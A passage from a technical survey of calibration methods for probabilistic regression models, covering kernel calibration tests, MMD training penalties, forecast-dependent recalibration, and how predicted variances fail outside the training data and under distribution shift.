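|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-reversed | 0 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Swapped | 0 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |

The Gaussian kernels have a width of 1. For the quiet and noisy inputs, k_Z is 1 if two cases have the same value of the conditioning variable (the forecast or the kind of input) and 0 otherwise. Conditioning on the forecast exposes the sign-reversed and swapped forecasters. The constant forecaster is distribution-calibrated, so only conditioning on the input exposes it.

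Marx and colleagues show that many kinds of calibration are matching problems of this form:

| Kind | What has to match | Given |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Y and Ŷ | nothing |
| Quantile | the PIT and a uniform variable | nothing |
| Threshold | the PIT and a uniform variable | whether F(t) is at most α, for every t and α |
| Group | Y and Ŷ | the group of X |
| Decision | Y and Ŷ | the best action according to the forecast |
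| Distribution | Y and Ŷ | the forecast |
| Local | Y and Ŷ | chosen features of X |
| Individual | Y and Ŷ | X |

Some of these conditions differ from the earlier definitions. For example, group calibration now compares outcomes rather than PIT values within each group. The sign-reversed forecaster satisfies this version in any group whose inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, even though its PIT values there are far from uniform.

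### Testing for distribution calibration

Regression models almost never issue the same forecast twice, so *Calibration tests beyond classification* (Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten, 2022) avoids estimating the distribution of outcomes after each forecast. It instead compares the distributions of the pairs (F, Y) and (F, Ŷ), with the forecast F as the conditioning variable. The squared kernel calibration error (SKCE) is the squared MMD between these two distributions. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the model is distribution-calibrated.

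To estimate the SKCE, one averages the following quantity over pairs of different cases i and j:

h = k_F(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) × [k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − E k(Ŷᵢ, yⱼ) − E k(yᵢ, Ŷⱼ) + E k(Ŷᵢ, Ŷⱼ)]

The expectations replace random draws from the forecasts, which makes the estimate less noisy. For normal forecasts and a Gaussian kernel they have exact formulas. Suppose that two evenings have the same forecast, a mean of 20°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and that the kernel width is also 2°C. Then k_F = 1, and h depends on the outcomes:

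| Outcomes | h |
|---|---|
| 24°C and 24°C | 1.06 |
| 24°C and 16°C | 0.06 |
| 21°C and 19°C | −0.14 |

For a calibrated model, the positive and negative values average to zero. Repeated misses in the same direction after similar forecasts raise the average.

The kernel for forecasts can be exp(−λd), where d is a distance between distributions. For normal distributions, d can be the Wasserstein distance, √((μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)²). With λ = 1 per °C, two forecasts whose means are 10°C apart have a similarity of at most 0.00005, so the pair has almost no effect on the estimate. The Wasserstein distance does not give a valid kernel for every family of distributions.

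In one example, Widmann and colleagues fitted a straight line to 100 points and used it to forecast normal distributions. On 50 further points, the predicted quantiles looked close to calibrated, but the kernel test rejected distribution calibration at the 5% level. The framework also covers forecasts of several numbers at once, for which the PIT has no direct equivalent.

The SKCE is less suitable for ranking models, because its size also depends on how varied their forecasts are. Suppose one model always issues the same forecast, and another issues ten very different forecasts equally often, each with the same mismatch as the first model's. Two randomly chosen forecasts from the second model are similar only a tenth of the time, so its SKCE is a tenth as large. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) proposes a measure for ranking models that compares the conditional distributions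 themselves instead of forecast-outcome pairs. *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (2024) tests the same condition in another way.

### Training on a conditional MMD

Marx and colleagues turn these measures into a training penalty. They draw an outcome from each forecast and estimate the squared MMD from the n cases in a batch:

(1/(n(n − 1))) Σ over i ≠ j of [k((yᵢ, zᵢ), (yⱼ, zⱼ)) + k((ŷᵢ, zᵢ), (ŷⱼ, zⱼ)) − k((yᵢ, zᵢ), (ŷⱼ, zⱼ)) − k((yⱼ, zⱼ), (ŷᵢ, zᵢ))]

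This estimate never compares an outcome with the draw from its own forecast. The loss of Cui and colleagues included that comparison, which favoured forecasts with too little variance when batches were small. Without it, the estimate is correct on average for any batch size, and batches of 64 cases were large enough in practice.

The full objective keeps the likelihood:

loss = Σ NLL + λ · MMD²

The NLL still compares each forecast with its own outcome, whereas Cui and colleagues dropped the NLL in their second stage. The weight λ sets the strength of the calibration penalty.

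Marx and colleagues tested this objective on five regression tasks with 53 to 280 features. Their networks output normal distributions. The penalty conditioned on the input, so in principle it enforced individual calibration. They also applied isotonic recalibration, fitted on validation data, to networks trained with and without the penalty. Each cell in the table gives the quantile calibration error and then the NLL, both averaged over 50 training runs.

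| Task (number of cases) | NLL only | NLL only, recalibrated | NLL + MMD | NLL + MMD, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime (1,992) | 0.220 / −0.716 | 0.154 / −0.387 | 0.164 / −0.778 | 0.105 / −0.660 |
| Blog comments (52,397) | 0.402 / 0.997 | 0.053 / 0.624 | 0.302 / 0.957 | 0.042 / 0.945 |
| Medical spending (33,005) | 0.078 / 1.535 | 0.059 / 1.808 | 0.059 / 1.532 | 0.045 / 1.780 |
| Superconductors (21,264) | 0.062 / 3.375 | 0.066 / 3.707 | 0.042 / 3.269 | 0.050 / 3.643 |
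| Facebook comments (40,949) | 0.334 / 0.634 | 0.063 / 0.734 | 0.258 / 0.605 | 0.054 / 0.639 |

The penalty improved both scores on every task and made each pass through the data only about 20% slower. On the two comment data sets, however, the calibration error stayed high until recalibration. A normal distribution probably suits comment counts poorly, and the penalty cannot change the shape of the forecast.

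On all five tasks, networks trained with the penalty also had lower calibration errors after recalibration. This conflicts with the larger study by Dheur and Ben Taieb, in which a penalty added little once a network was recalibrated. The two studies used different penalties and networks. Dheur and Ben Taieb's networks could output more flexible distributions, so the benefit may depend on how restricted the forecasts are.

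The experiments provide less evidence about individual calibration. Both calibration scores that Marx and colleagues report for these tasks average over all inputs, so they cannot show whether conditioning on the input worked. The most direct evidence comes from a separate experiment on wheat yields in US counties, in which the penalty conditioned on latitude and longitude. On a map for 1995, a year left out of training, calibration errors within local neighbourhoods were visibly smaller with the penalty than without it.

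Marx and colleagues warn that training for calibration does not guarantee calibration on new data unless one can show that the objective is also low there. For example, if a network has memorized its training outcomes, the pooled MMD is zero, and so is the penalty, whatever the conditioning variable. Marx and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating on held-out data after training. They also caution that the MMD depends on the kernel, so it is hard to tell from its value alone how well calibrated a model is.

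### Calibration for a decision

Detecting every difference between two distributions can take a lot of data, but a user with a particular decision to make may not need all of them to disappear. Suppose an electricity company decides each evening whether to prepare a reserve plant, which it needs only if the next day is hotter than 30°C. On 100 evenings, the model gives a 20% chance of such heat, so the company leaves the plant off and expects to be wrong 20 times. If 60 of those days are hot, the company is wrong 60 times, but it would have been wrong only 40 times if it had prepared the plant every evening.

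Decision calibration rules this out by requiring that the average loss from each action match the loss that the forecasts imply. If the two match given the forecast, the company can work out its expected losses before seeing any outcomes. Acting as if the forecasts were correct is then at least as good as any other rule that uses only the forecasts. A rule that also used the weather readings could still do better.

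Marx and colleagues obtain this kind of calibration by changing the kernel for outcomes. For a threshold c, they use

k_Y(y, y′) = tanh(y − c) · tanh(y′ − c)

This is near 1 when both outcomes are well above or well below the threshold, and near −1 when they are on opposite sides. For squared-error losses, matching the averages of y and y² is enough.

The threshold kernel gave a lower decision calibration error than a Gaussian kernel on all five tasks. The error was about 25% lower on both comment data sets but only 2% lower on medical spending. The NLL changed little except on the crime data, where it worsened from −0.778 to −0.657. The error measure averages over all cases, so it shows only whether outcomes exceed the threshold as often overall as the forecasts imply. Some published values are around 4, although the stated formula cannot exceed √2. The published values must be on a different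 scale, so only comparisons within a data set are meaningful.

### Recalibration that depends on the forecast

The recalibration step that Marx and colleagues recommend makes PIT values uniform, which does not ensure distribution calibration. A method that aims for distribution calibration has to correct different forecasts differently, replacing each forecast F with the distribution of outcomes that follow F. To estimate that distribution, it has to use outcomes that followed similar forecasts.

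Song and colleagues do this with a correction that has three parameters. If the original forecast gives a cumulative probability q, the corrected one gives

1 / (1 + exp(−(a ln q − b ln(1 − q) + c)))

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the forecast doesn't change. With a = b = 0.5 and c = 0, a cumulative probability of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%, which widens the forecast. The parameter c shifts the forecast, and unequal a and b skew it. A Gaussian process, a statistical model for smooth functions, predicts all three parameters from the forecast's mean and variance, so similar forecasts get similar corrections.

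In a simulation, half of 360 outcomes followed the line y = 0.5x and half followed y = 0, with noise around both. Linear regression predicted a single bell curve between the two lines. Its quantiles were already nearly calibrated, so isotonic recalibration changed little. Song and colleagues' method recovered two separate peaks where the lines were far apart, because x, and therefore the distance between the lines, could be determined from the predicted mean.

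On six real data sets, the method usually improved the NLL. For a neural network predicting aerofoil noise, the NLL fell from 5.96 to about 3.7, compared with 5.04 after isotonic recalibration. However, Song and colleagues fitted the corrections on the same data they used to fit the original models. Their method also works only for normal forecasts and assumes that three parameters can describe the error.

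*Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2022) drops the restriction to normal forecasts. It describes each forecast by nine of its quantiles, from 10% to 90%. A small second network, trained on held-out cases, takes these nine numbers and a level τ and predicts the τ-quantile of the outcome. Training minimizes the pinball loss over random levels. This loss is proper, so its expected value is lowest when the network outputs the true distribution of outcomes given the nine numbers.

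Kuleshov and Deshpande prove that, with enough data, the calibration error goes to zero and the overall score gets no worse. The proof assumes that the second network can learn this distribution. They argue that this assumption is realistic because the second network takes only nine numbers as input, however many the original model takes. Song and colleagues' method is a special case of Kuleshov and Deshpande's framework, with a Gaussian process in place of the second network.

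The experiments covered three kinds of model on eight small data sets. On pinball loss, the new method matched or beat isotonic recalibration in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and data set, and the method of Song and colleagues in 23. The largest gain was for linear regression on the resistance of yacht hulls, where the pinball loss fell from 2.43 to 0.35 and the average error from 6.17 to 0.90. A gain that large means the method corrected the predictions as well as their uncertainty. A straight line fits this relationship badly, but the second network could learn which outcomes follow each prediction.

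The pinball loss measures calibration and sharpness together, so these results do not show how close the forecasts came to distribution calibration. Chung and colleagues also identified a risk that training with the pinball loss makes forecasts sharper but less calibrated. Kuleshov and Deshpande report no significant overfitting, though they held out at most 500 cases for recalibration.

### Recalibration without a fixed form

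*Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration* builds the corrected forecast directly from held-out outcomes, giving more weight to those that followed similar forecasts. The weights come from a conditional mean embedding, which estimates the average kernel curve of the outcomes given the forecast. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the forecasts q₁, …, qₙ and outcomes y₁, …, yₙ of n held-out cases, and compute the matrix K of similarities between the forecasts.
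2. For a new forecast q, compute the vector k of its similarities to the held-out forecasts.
3. Compute the weights β = (K + λI)⁻¹k, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number.
4. Find the closest weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. The corrected forecast gives each held-out outcome its weight as a probability.

Suppose that three held-out forecasts have means of 20, 21 and 23°C and the same standard deviation, and that the outcomes were 23, 20 and 26°C. The new forecast has a mean of 19.5°C. With a Gaussian kernel of width 2°C on the means and λ = 0.1, step 3 gives weights of 0.90, 0.005 and −0.07. Step 4 is necessary because a probability cannot be negative, and it changes the weights to 0.95, 0.05 and 0. The corrected forecast gives a 95% chance of 23°C and a 5% chance of 20°C. In practice, three cases are far too few.

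The number λ stabilizes the weights. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) explains that without λ, the theory needs assumptions that Gaussian kernels often violate, even in the simple case where the outcome is independent of the conditioning variable. The estimate converges to the right answer only if λ shrinks slowly towards zero as the amount of data grows.

Step 1 can be expensive, because it compares every pair of forecasts, and each forecast may itself be a sample of many values. The paper's kernel for forecasts is exp(−σ²D), where σ is a bandwidth setting and D is the energy distance:

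D = 2E|M − M*| − E|M − M′| − E|M* − M*′|

M and M′ are independent draws from one forecast, and M* and M*′ are independent draws from the other. D is twice the expected increase in CRPS from issuing one forecast when outcomes follow the other. For samples of m values, sorting allows D to be computed in about m log m operations, compared with about m² for a general kernel. With 1,000 values per forecast, this is roughly 10,000 operations instead of a million.

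### What recalibration can and cannot restore

The same paper shows which part of a model's score recalibration can improve. For any proper score, one can add and subtract the score of the corrected forecast, the distribution of Y given F. This splits the expected score into the three parts mentioned earlier:

expected score = calibration error + lack of sharpness + noise

The calibration error is the expected penalty for issuing F when outcomes follow the corrected forecast. The lack of sharpness measures how much the input could still reveal about the outcome once the forecast is known. This differs from the width of the forecasts, which is the usual meaning of sharpness. The noise is the score of a perfect forecaster. For the quiet and noisy inputs, the parts of the expected CRPS are:

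| Forecaster | Calibration error | Lack of sharpness | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0 | 1.128 | 1.128 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.067 | 1.128 | 1.195 |
| Swapped | 0.266 | 0 | 1.128 | 1.395 |

The swapped forecaster has the worst score, but exact recalibration would make it ideal. Its forecasts still distinguish quiet inputs from noisy ones, so recalibration only requires learning which outcomes follow each forecast. The constant forecaster has a better score, but recalibration cannot improve it because it gives the same forecast for every input. The paper proves that, in general, exact recalibration removes the calibration error and leaves the lack of sharpness unchanged.

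The benchmark covers ten real data sets and one simulated one, with four kinds of model and 20 random splits of most data sets. The paper applies the test of Widmann and colleagues to each result. Forecasts from the new method usually passed, while on most data sets the test rejected the original models and those recalibrated by the two older methods. Isotonic recalibration still made PIT values the most uniform.

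The test somewhat favours the new method, because both use the same kernel for forecasts. But the test ran on separate data, so the method could not pass simply by fitting the test cases. Passing is weak evidence on the smallest data sets, where the test had as few as 31 cases.

The next table gives the CRPS of heteroscedastic networks relative to that of the original network, so values below 1 are improvements. The second column shows the result of adding the held-out cases to the training data instead of using them for recalibration.

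| Data set (test cases) | Trained on all the data | New method | Isotonic | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht (31) | 0.690 | 1.276 | 0.997 | 0.905 |
| Housing (51) | 0.955 | 1.150 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Wine (160) | 0.996 | 0.901 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Naval propulsion (1,193) | 1.104 | 0.417 | 0.882 | 0.896 |
| Bike sharing (1,738) | 0.950 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.003 |
| Protein structure (4,573) | 0.975 | 0.937 | 0.995 | 0.991 |

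The new method did badly on the yacht data, where it had only about 55 held-out cases to learn from. Of the 44 combinations of model and data set, the new method had the best CRPS in 20 and training on all the data in 21. For the three kinds of neural network alone, training on all the data was best in 19 combinations and the new method in 11. A user who cares only about CRPS may therefore do better to train on the held-out data than to use them to improve calibration.

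The corrected forecasts also consist entirely of outcomes that occurred in the held-out data, so they give zero probability to anything more extreme. This matters if rare extremes are the main danger. According to the paper, going beyond the observed outcomes would require assumptions about the distribution.

### Mismatch at a single input

A user who needs reliable forecasts for particular inputs has to condition on the input. Young, Sinema and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Calibration*, call a model conditionally congruent if its forecast equals the true distribution at every input, which is the same as individual calibration. Their conditional congruence error (CCE) estimates the mismatch between the two distributions at any chosen input x.

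The CCE uses the same kind of weights as the 2026 recalibration method, but based on similar inputs instead of similar forecasts. With one draw ŷᵢ from the forecast for each of n test cases, it is

CCE(x)² = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ [k(yᵢ, yⱼ) + k(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) − k(yᵢ, ŷⱼ) − k(ŷᵢ, yⱼ)]

where w = (K + nλI)⁻¹k(x), K contains the similarities between test inputs, and k(x) contains their similarities to x. For images, Young and colleagues first convert each picture into a list of numbers with CLIP, a pretrained network, and measure similarity between the lists.

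In their main example, X comes from N(0, 1) and Y from N(3X, 1). The model always predicts the pooled distribution of Y, N(0, 10), so its quantile calibration is nearly perfect. With their kernel for outcomes, the exact distances that the CCE is meant to estimate are 0.33 at x = 0, 0.61 at x = 1 and 0.95 at x = 2. At x = 0 the forecast has the correct mean but is too wide, while at x = 2 it is too wide and its mean is 6 units too low.

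Young and colleagues also tested the CCE on three networks that count people in photographs. The average CCE rose for all three as the researchers blurred the images, added noise to the counts, or blended pairs of images and their counts.

The estimate gets around the impossibility result of Zhao and colleagues by assuming that similar inputs have similar outcome distributions. Even when this assumption holds, the estimate smooths out differences between similar inputs. Young and colleagues fix λ at 0.1, so some of this smoothing remains however much data they have. The sum also compares each outcome with the draw from its own forecast, so even a perfect model has a CCE above zero. The excess is larger when only a few cases have most of the weight.

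Computing the CCE at x doesn't require an observed outcome there, so Young and colleagues propose using it to judge how reliable a model is on new inputs. This works only if there are test cases nearby. Under the theorem behind the method, if the exact distance is zero almost everywhere, then the forecasts are correct except on a set of inputs with probability zero. That set can include every input outside the support of the input distribution.

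With a Gaussian kernel for inputs, the estimate can be misleading far from the test data. An input five kernel widths from the nearest test case has a similarity of at most 0.000004 to any of them. All the weights are then close to zero, and so is the CCE, which would suggest a perfect forecast. Young and colleagues use a cubic polynomial kernel, whose similarities do not fade with distance like this. Far from the data, however, its weights only extend a cubic trend fitted elsewhere, and there are no outcomes to check that trend against.

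## Predicted variance where there are no data

The lack of outcomes far from the data limits every measure of calibration, not only kernel estimates. A model can meet every definition of calibration given so far and still output a tiny variance for an input unlike any in its data, no matter how wrong its prediction is.

### Inputs of probability zero

Suppose that two models, F and G, issue the same forecast for every input outside some region A. The definitions of calibration are conditions on the probabilities of events, such as "the PIT is at most 0.9" or "the outcome is inside the interval". Whether such an event happens depends only on the input X, the outcome Y and the model's forecast for X. When X is outside A, the event happens for both models or for neither. The two probabilities can therefore differ only through cases in A:

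|P(event for F) − P(event for G)| ≤ P(X is in A)

If A has probability zero, every such probability is the same for F and G. The conditional probabilities in the stricter definitions are also the same, because their conditions differ only for cases in A. F therefore satisfies a given kind of calibration exactly when G does. This includes individual calibration, which requires a correct forecast for all inputs except a set of probability zero. Expected scores such as the NLL, the CRPS and the MMD are averages over cases, so they are equal too. A test set drawn from the same distribution contains no inputs from A, so the measured scores are identical.

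The inputs outside the support, the region where the data distribution puts probability, form a set of this kind. A model can forecast anything there without affecting its calibration.

If A instead has a small probability e, the inequality implies that the forecasts in A can change the coverage of an interval, and the share of PIT values below any level, by at most e. In a group that makes up a share δ of the population, they can change coverage by at most e/δ. If e = 1%, coverage changes by at most 1 percentage point overall and 10 points in a group that makes up a tenth of the population.

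If a model receives inputs only from the distribution on which it was tested, inputs from a region of probability zero never occur, so wrong forecasts for them do no harm. Under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the data used for fitting or calibration, inputs from a region that had probability zero in the test may become common.

With continuous measurements, any single input has probability zero, even in the middle of the data. But a smooth model's forecast cannot change at one such input without also changing at neighbouring inputs, which together have positive probability. Outside the support, its forecasts can change over a whole region without penalty.

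### Two models with identical scores

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each outcome equals its input plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Models A and B both predict a mean of x for input x, and a standard deviation of 0.1 for inputs from 0 to 1. At input 3, model A still predicts a standard deviation of 0.1, while model B predicts a standard deviation of 2.

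Suppose the outcome stops rising at input 1.5 and stays level after that. At input 3, both models predict 3, but the outcome is about 1.5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% intervals, inputs 0 to 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Expected NLL, inputs 0 to 1 | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| Expected CRPS, inputs 0 to 1 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 90% interval at input 3 | 2.84 to 3.16 | −0.29 to 6.29 |
| Error at input 3, in standard deviations | 15 | 0.75 |

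Model A's forecast gives an error of 15 standard deviations a probability of less than one in 10⁵⁰, while the same error is unremarkable under model B's forecast. Yet any test on inputs from 0 to 1 gives the two models exactly the same scores.

If the outcome keeps rising in a straight line, model A is exactly right at input 3 and model B's interval is twenty times too wide. The data from 0 to 1 are the same whether or not the line continues, so they cannot be used to determine which standard deviation is correct. Preferring model B requires an assumption, for example that a prediction should be trusted less the further it is from the data.

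*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) uses a simpler case to show that such an assumption can conflict with calibration. Suppose that an event has happened in the only trial so far. The observed frequency, which is correct on average over repeated experiments, gives a probability of 100% for the next trial. Assuming at the start that all values of the probability are equally likely gives an estimate of 2/3 instead. This estimate is biased towards 1/2 but much less overconfident. With 700 events in 1,000 trials, the two estimates are practically the same, 70.0% and 69.96%. The bias therefore matters only where data are scarce, which is where it is desirable.

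Grefsrud and colleagues also compared six methods on synthetic data with two classes. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test data, but none of the deep learning methods consistently became more uncertain far from the training data. Scores averaged over a whole test set could not reveal this, because inputs similar to the training data dominate the average.

### Rare failures in the test data

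Now let 1% of cases lie near input 3, with the rest between 0 and 1. Model A's 90% intervals miss every outcome in the 1% and contain 90% of the others, so its overall coverage is

0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 0% = 89.1%

In a test of 1,000 cases, a measured coverage of 90% has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, which is larger than the drop of 0.9 points. The drop raises the expected number of outcomes outside their intervals from 100 to 109, a difference that chance alone often produces. A test at the 5% level would need about 7,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

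Recalibration can remove even this sign. Widening all the intervals by 3% raises the coverage of the ordinary cases to 90.9% and the overall coverage to exactly 90%. The interval at input 3 then extends 0.169 on either side of the mean instead of 0.164, and still misses by a wide margin.

Some scores are more sensitive than coverage. The table assumes that 1% of test cases are at input 3.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
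|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| CRPS | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| NLL | 0.24 | −0.86 |

The NLL's sensitivity to a few large misses is an advantage here. A single miss of 15 standard deviations has a penalty of about 111, which separates the models clearly. Checking the cases near input 3 as a group also works. The test contains about ten of them, and a calibrated model would miss all ten with a probability of only one in ten billion. But someone has to think of checking that group, and the test set has to include it. If the region has a probability of 0.1%, a test of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none of it, and then no score can reveal the failure.

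### What sets the variance output

A heteroscedastic network can behave like model A because it has no training examples at input 3, so no term in its loss determines the variance there. The variance it predicts at that input results from weights fitted to data elsewhere.

A small network shows this explicitly. Let its standard deviation be

log σ(x) = log 0.1 + c × max(0, x − 1)

The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, a standard building block of neural networks. For inputs from 0 to 1 it is zero, so σ is 0.1 for any weight c. The derivative of the loss with respect to c is therefore zero at every training input, and training leaves c at its random starting value. At input 3, σ is 2 if c = 1.5, as in model B, and 0.1 if c = 0, as in model A. If c = −1.5, σ is 0.005, which would make the error 300 standard deviations. A penalty on large weights does not help, because it pulls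 c towards zero and so towards the overconfident model A.

In a larger network most weights affect both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the predicted variance often continues a trend from the data. If the noise falls from 0.2 at input 0 to 0.1 at input 1, and the network has learned log σ as a straight line, it predicts a standard deviation of 0.025 at input 3. This is smaller than its prediction anywhere in the training data, and the error of 1.5 is 60 standard deviations.

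The error of the predicted mean is often largest far from the data, where there are no residuals to train the variance on. Some models are designed so that their variance grows with distance from the data, but the normal NLL does not make a network do this.

### Applying a correction where nobody has checked it

Recalibration does not make the predicted variance reliable where there are no data, because the held-out cases used to fit the correction usually come from the same region as the training data. The correction is then applied to every new forecast, including those for unfamiliar inputs.

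If both models had reported half the correct standard deviation between 0 and 1, scaling would double all their standard deviations. If model A still reports 0.1 at input 3, scaling raises it to 0.2, and the error is still 7.5 standard deviations. Only a factor of at least 9.1 would bring the outcome inside model A's 90% interval, and no case between 0 and 1 would justify such a factor. Scaling can also do harm. If the models had reported twice the correct standard deviation between 0 and 1, scaling would reduce model B's standard deviation at input 3 from 2 to 1, halving its safety margin there because of cases that have nothing to do with input 3.

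The PIT map fitted earlier to 20 days would do no better, because it gives zero probability to outcomes beyond its most extreme held-out values, including one 15 standard deviations away.

Importance weighting is a common remedy for distribution shift. It weights each held-out case by the probability of its input in use divided by that input's probability in the held-out data. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which concerns the recalibration of language models that grade answers, notes that this works only if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same and the support of the held-out data covers the inputs met in use.

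If the region near input 3 makes up 1% of 1,000 held-out cases but 40% of the cases in use, its ten cases each get a weight of 40 and the others get a weight of about 0.6. The weighted sample is only as informative as about 60 equally weighted cases, but reweighting still works in principle. If the region contains no held-out cases, no cases can receive the extra weight.

Classification has the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested temperature scaling on models that classify satellite images. Temperature scaling is the equivalent of multiplying all standard deviations by one constant. A temperature fitted on clear images hardly changed the calibration error on heavily clouded ones, which went from 0.400 to 0.403.

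### Image regression under distribution shift

In 2023 there was little systematic evidence of how regression models behave under distribution shift. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) studied this in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* They built a benchmark of twelve image data sets, each with 6,592 to 20,614 training images. Two have no shift, four are variants of those two with part of the outcome range missing from the training images, and six use real images from changed conditions. For each method they trained 20 networks and averaged the results over five networks or five ensembles.

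Before testing, they calibrated every method's 90% intervals on validation images from the training distribution, adding the same amount to both ends of every interval so that coverage on those images was exactly 90%. The table gives coverage on the test images for three of the five basic methods. Conformal prediction here uses absolute residuals, so its intervals all have the same width. The ensemble consists of five heteroscedastic networks.

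| Task | Training data → test data | Conformal | Heteroscedastic network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell count | no shift | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Cell count | 50–150 cells → 1–200 | 55% | 54% | 59% |
| Cell count | gap from 50 to 150 → 1–200 | 64% | 66% | 71% |
| Chair angle | no shift | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Chair angle | 15–75° → 0–90° | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Chair angle | gap from 30 to 60° → 0–90° | 66% | 69% | 73% |
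| Regional wealth | other African countries | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| Heart volume | contracted → filled hearts | 60% | 73% | 80% |
| Brain tumour size | other scans, same source | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| Skin lesion size | Austria → Australia | 71% | 80% | 82% |
| Area of cell nuclei | other hospitals | 84% | 59% | 55% |
| Building area | US cities → rural Austria | 64% | 70% | 81% |

Without a shift, coverage was close to 90% for all the methods. With a shift, it was below 90% in every case, and it kept falling as Gustafsson and colleagues extended the test range further beyond the training range.

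If the angles of the test chairs are spread evenly, two thirds of the chairs are within the training range. Intervals that cover 90% of those chairs and none of the others would cover 60% overall. The three methods in the table covered 62%, so they must have missed nearly every chair outside the range. A similar estimate for the cell images with counts outside the training range gives coverage between 10% and 27%, depending on the method.

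The results for cell nuclei show that predicting a variance can be worse than not predicting one. On the validation images, the heteroscedastic network's intervals were wider on average than the conformal ones (1,212 pixels against 994), but on images from other hospitals they contained far fewer outcomes. This would happen if the network predicted small variances for the new images, though Gustafsson and colleagues say the cause is unclear.

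Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only for exchangeable data, so its failure here doesn't contradict the guarantee. Gustafsson and colleagues warn that such guarantees can give users a false sense of security. Shifts differ in severity, though. For regional wealth and brain tumours, where the shift was probably mild, coverage stayed between 82% and 89% for all five basic methods.

Gustafsson and colleagues also tested rejecting unfamiliar images. They fitted a probability density to the network's internal features for the training images and rejected any new image whose density was lower than that of 95% of the validation images. On the cell images with counts from 1 to 200, this raised the heteroscedastic network's coverage from 54% to 89% but rejected 46% of the images. On the heart images, it rejected 29% and raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. Rejection works only if the features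 reflect what makes an image unfamiliar. The simple density model worked for the synthetic images but mostly not for the real ones.

### A missing chemical element

Chemists and materials scientists often use a model's uncertainty to decide which cases to label next, a procedure called active learning. Each label may require a lengthy calculation or experiment, so they choose the cases the model is least certain about. These are often unlike the training data, and calibration has not been checked on them.

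Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails*, trained networks to predict properties of crystals after removing every compound that contains fluorine or, in a second experiment, iron. Each experiment used about 56,000 to 58,000 training compounds and 14,000 familiar test compounds, with 1,087 unfamiliar compounds for fluorine and 817 for iron. One measure of uncertainty was the spread of predictions among five networks trained from different random starts.

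The average error in formation energy rose from 0.036 to 1.091 eV per atom on the fluorine compounds, a factor of 30, but only from 0.037 to 0.064 on the iron compounds. How much the error rises on crystals containing an element missing from the training data therefore depends heavily on the element.

Dale and colleagues then recalibrated the uncertainties on the familiar test compounds, with a linear formula and, separately, with a small neural network, and applied both corrections to the unfamiliar compounds. In the fluorine experiment, the neural network brought the calibration error on familiar compounds close to zero, but the linear formula worked slightly better on the unfamiliar ones. Across the experiments, calibration sometimes improved on familiar compounds while getting worse on unfamiliar ones, and sometimes the reverse. They conclude that the original uncertainties could describe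 unfamiliar compounds better than the recalibrated ones.

This conclusion depends on how they measured calibration. They say their calibration curves compare the uncertainties with the errors on familiar test compounds. If they also used those errors to assess the uncertainties for unfamiliar compounds, the curves do not show how well those uncertainties match the errors on the unfamiliar compounds.

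The active learning results do not have this problem. Dale and colleagues added unfamiliar compounds to the training data, starting with the most uncertain, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. For formation energy with fluorine, choosing compounds at random worked as well as choosing the most uncertain ones, or better, until a fifth of the available compounds had been added, with or without recalibration. With iron, the five-network ensemble did better than random choice on average, but the difference was within the margin of error.

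Recalibration with the linear formula was unlikely to help much. Multiplying every uncertainty by a positive constant and adding another constant leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot correct a poor ranking of the compounds by uncertainty.

### When recalibration saved labels

Work on molecules suggests the opposite. Garain (2024), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification in Chemical Modeling*, concludes that recalibration can avoid redundant computations when a model is underconfident. In 2026 the same group tested this on acrolein, a small molecule, in a setting meant to be hard to generalize to. Selecting shapes of the molecule with isotonically recalibrated uncertainties instead of the original ones gave similar accuracy with 4,546 fewer training points, a reduction of more than 20%.

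Several differences explain why recalibration helped here and not in the fluorine experiment. First, the acrolein ensemble tended to be underconfident, so the correction had to shrink its uncertainties. Suppose a chemist labels every shape with a reported standard deviation above 0.1, and the real errors are half as large as reported. Halving the standard deviations removes all shapes between 0.1 and 0.2 from the list of shapes to label, and labeling them would have added little. For an overconfident model, the correction would lengthen the list.

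How cases are selected also matters. Isotonic recalibration does not reverse the order of the uncertainties, so it would have made almost no difference to choosing, say, the 500 most uncertain shapes. The saving must come from a cut-off in absolute units, where the scale of the uncertainties determines which shapes are selected. Dale and colleagues instead selected by rank.

The kind of novelty also differed. New shapes of one molecule contain the same atoms in other positions, while a fluorine compound contains an element absent from the network's training data. Finally, the acrolein experiment compared recalibrated uncertainties with the original ones, whereas Dale and colleagues mainly compared uncertainty-based choice with random choice. Recalibration can improve on a wasteful cut-off without making uncertainty-based choice better than random choice.

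### Higher energies and new molecules

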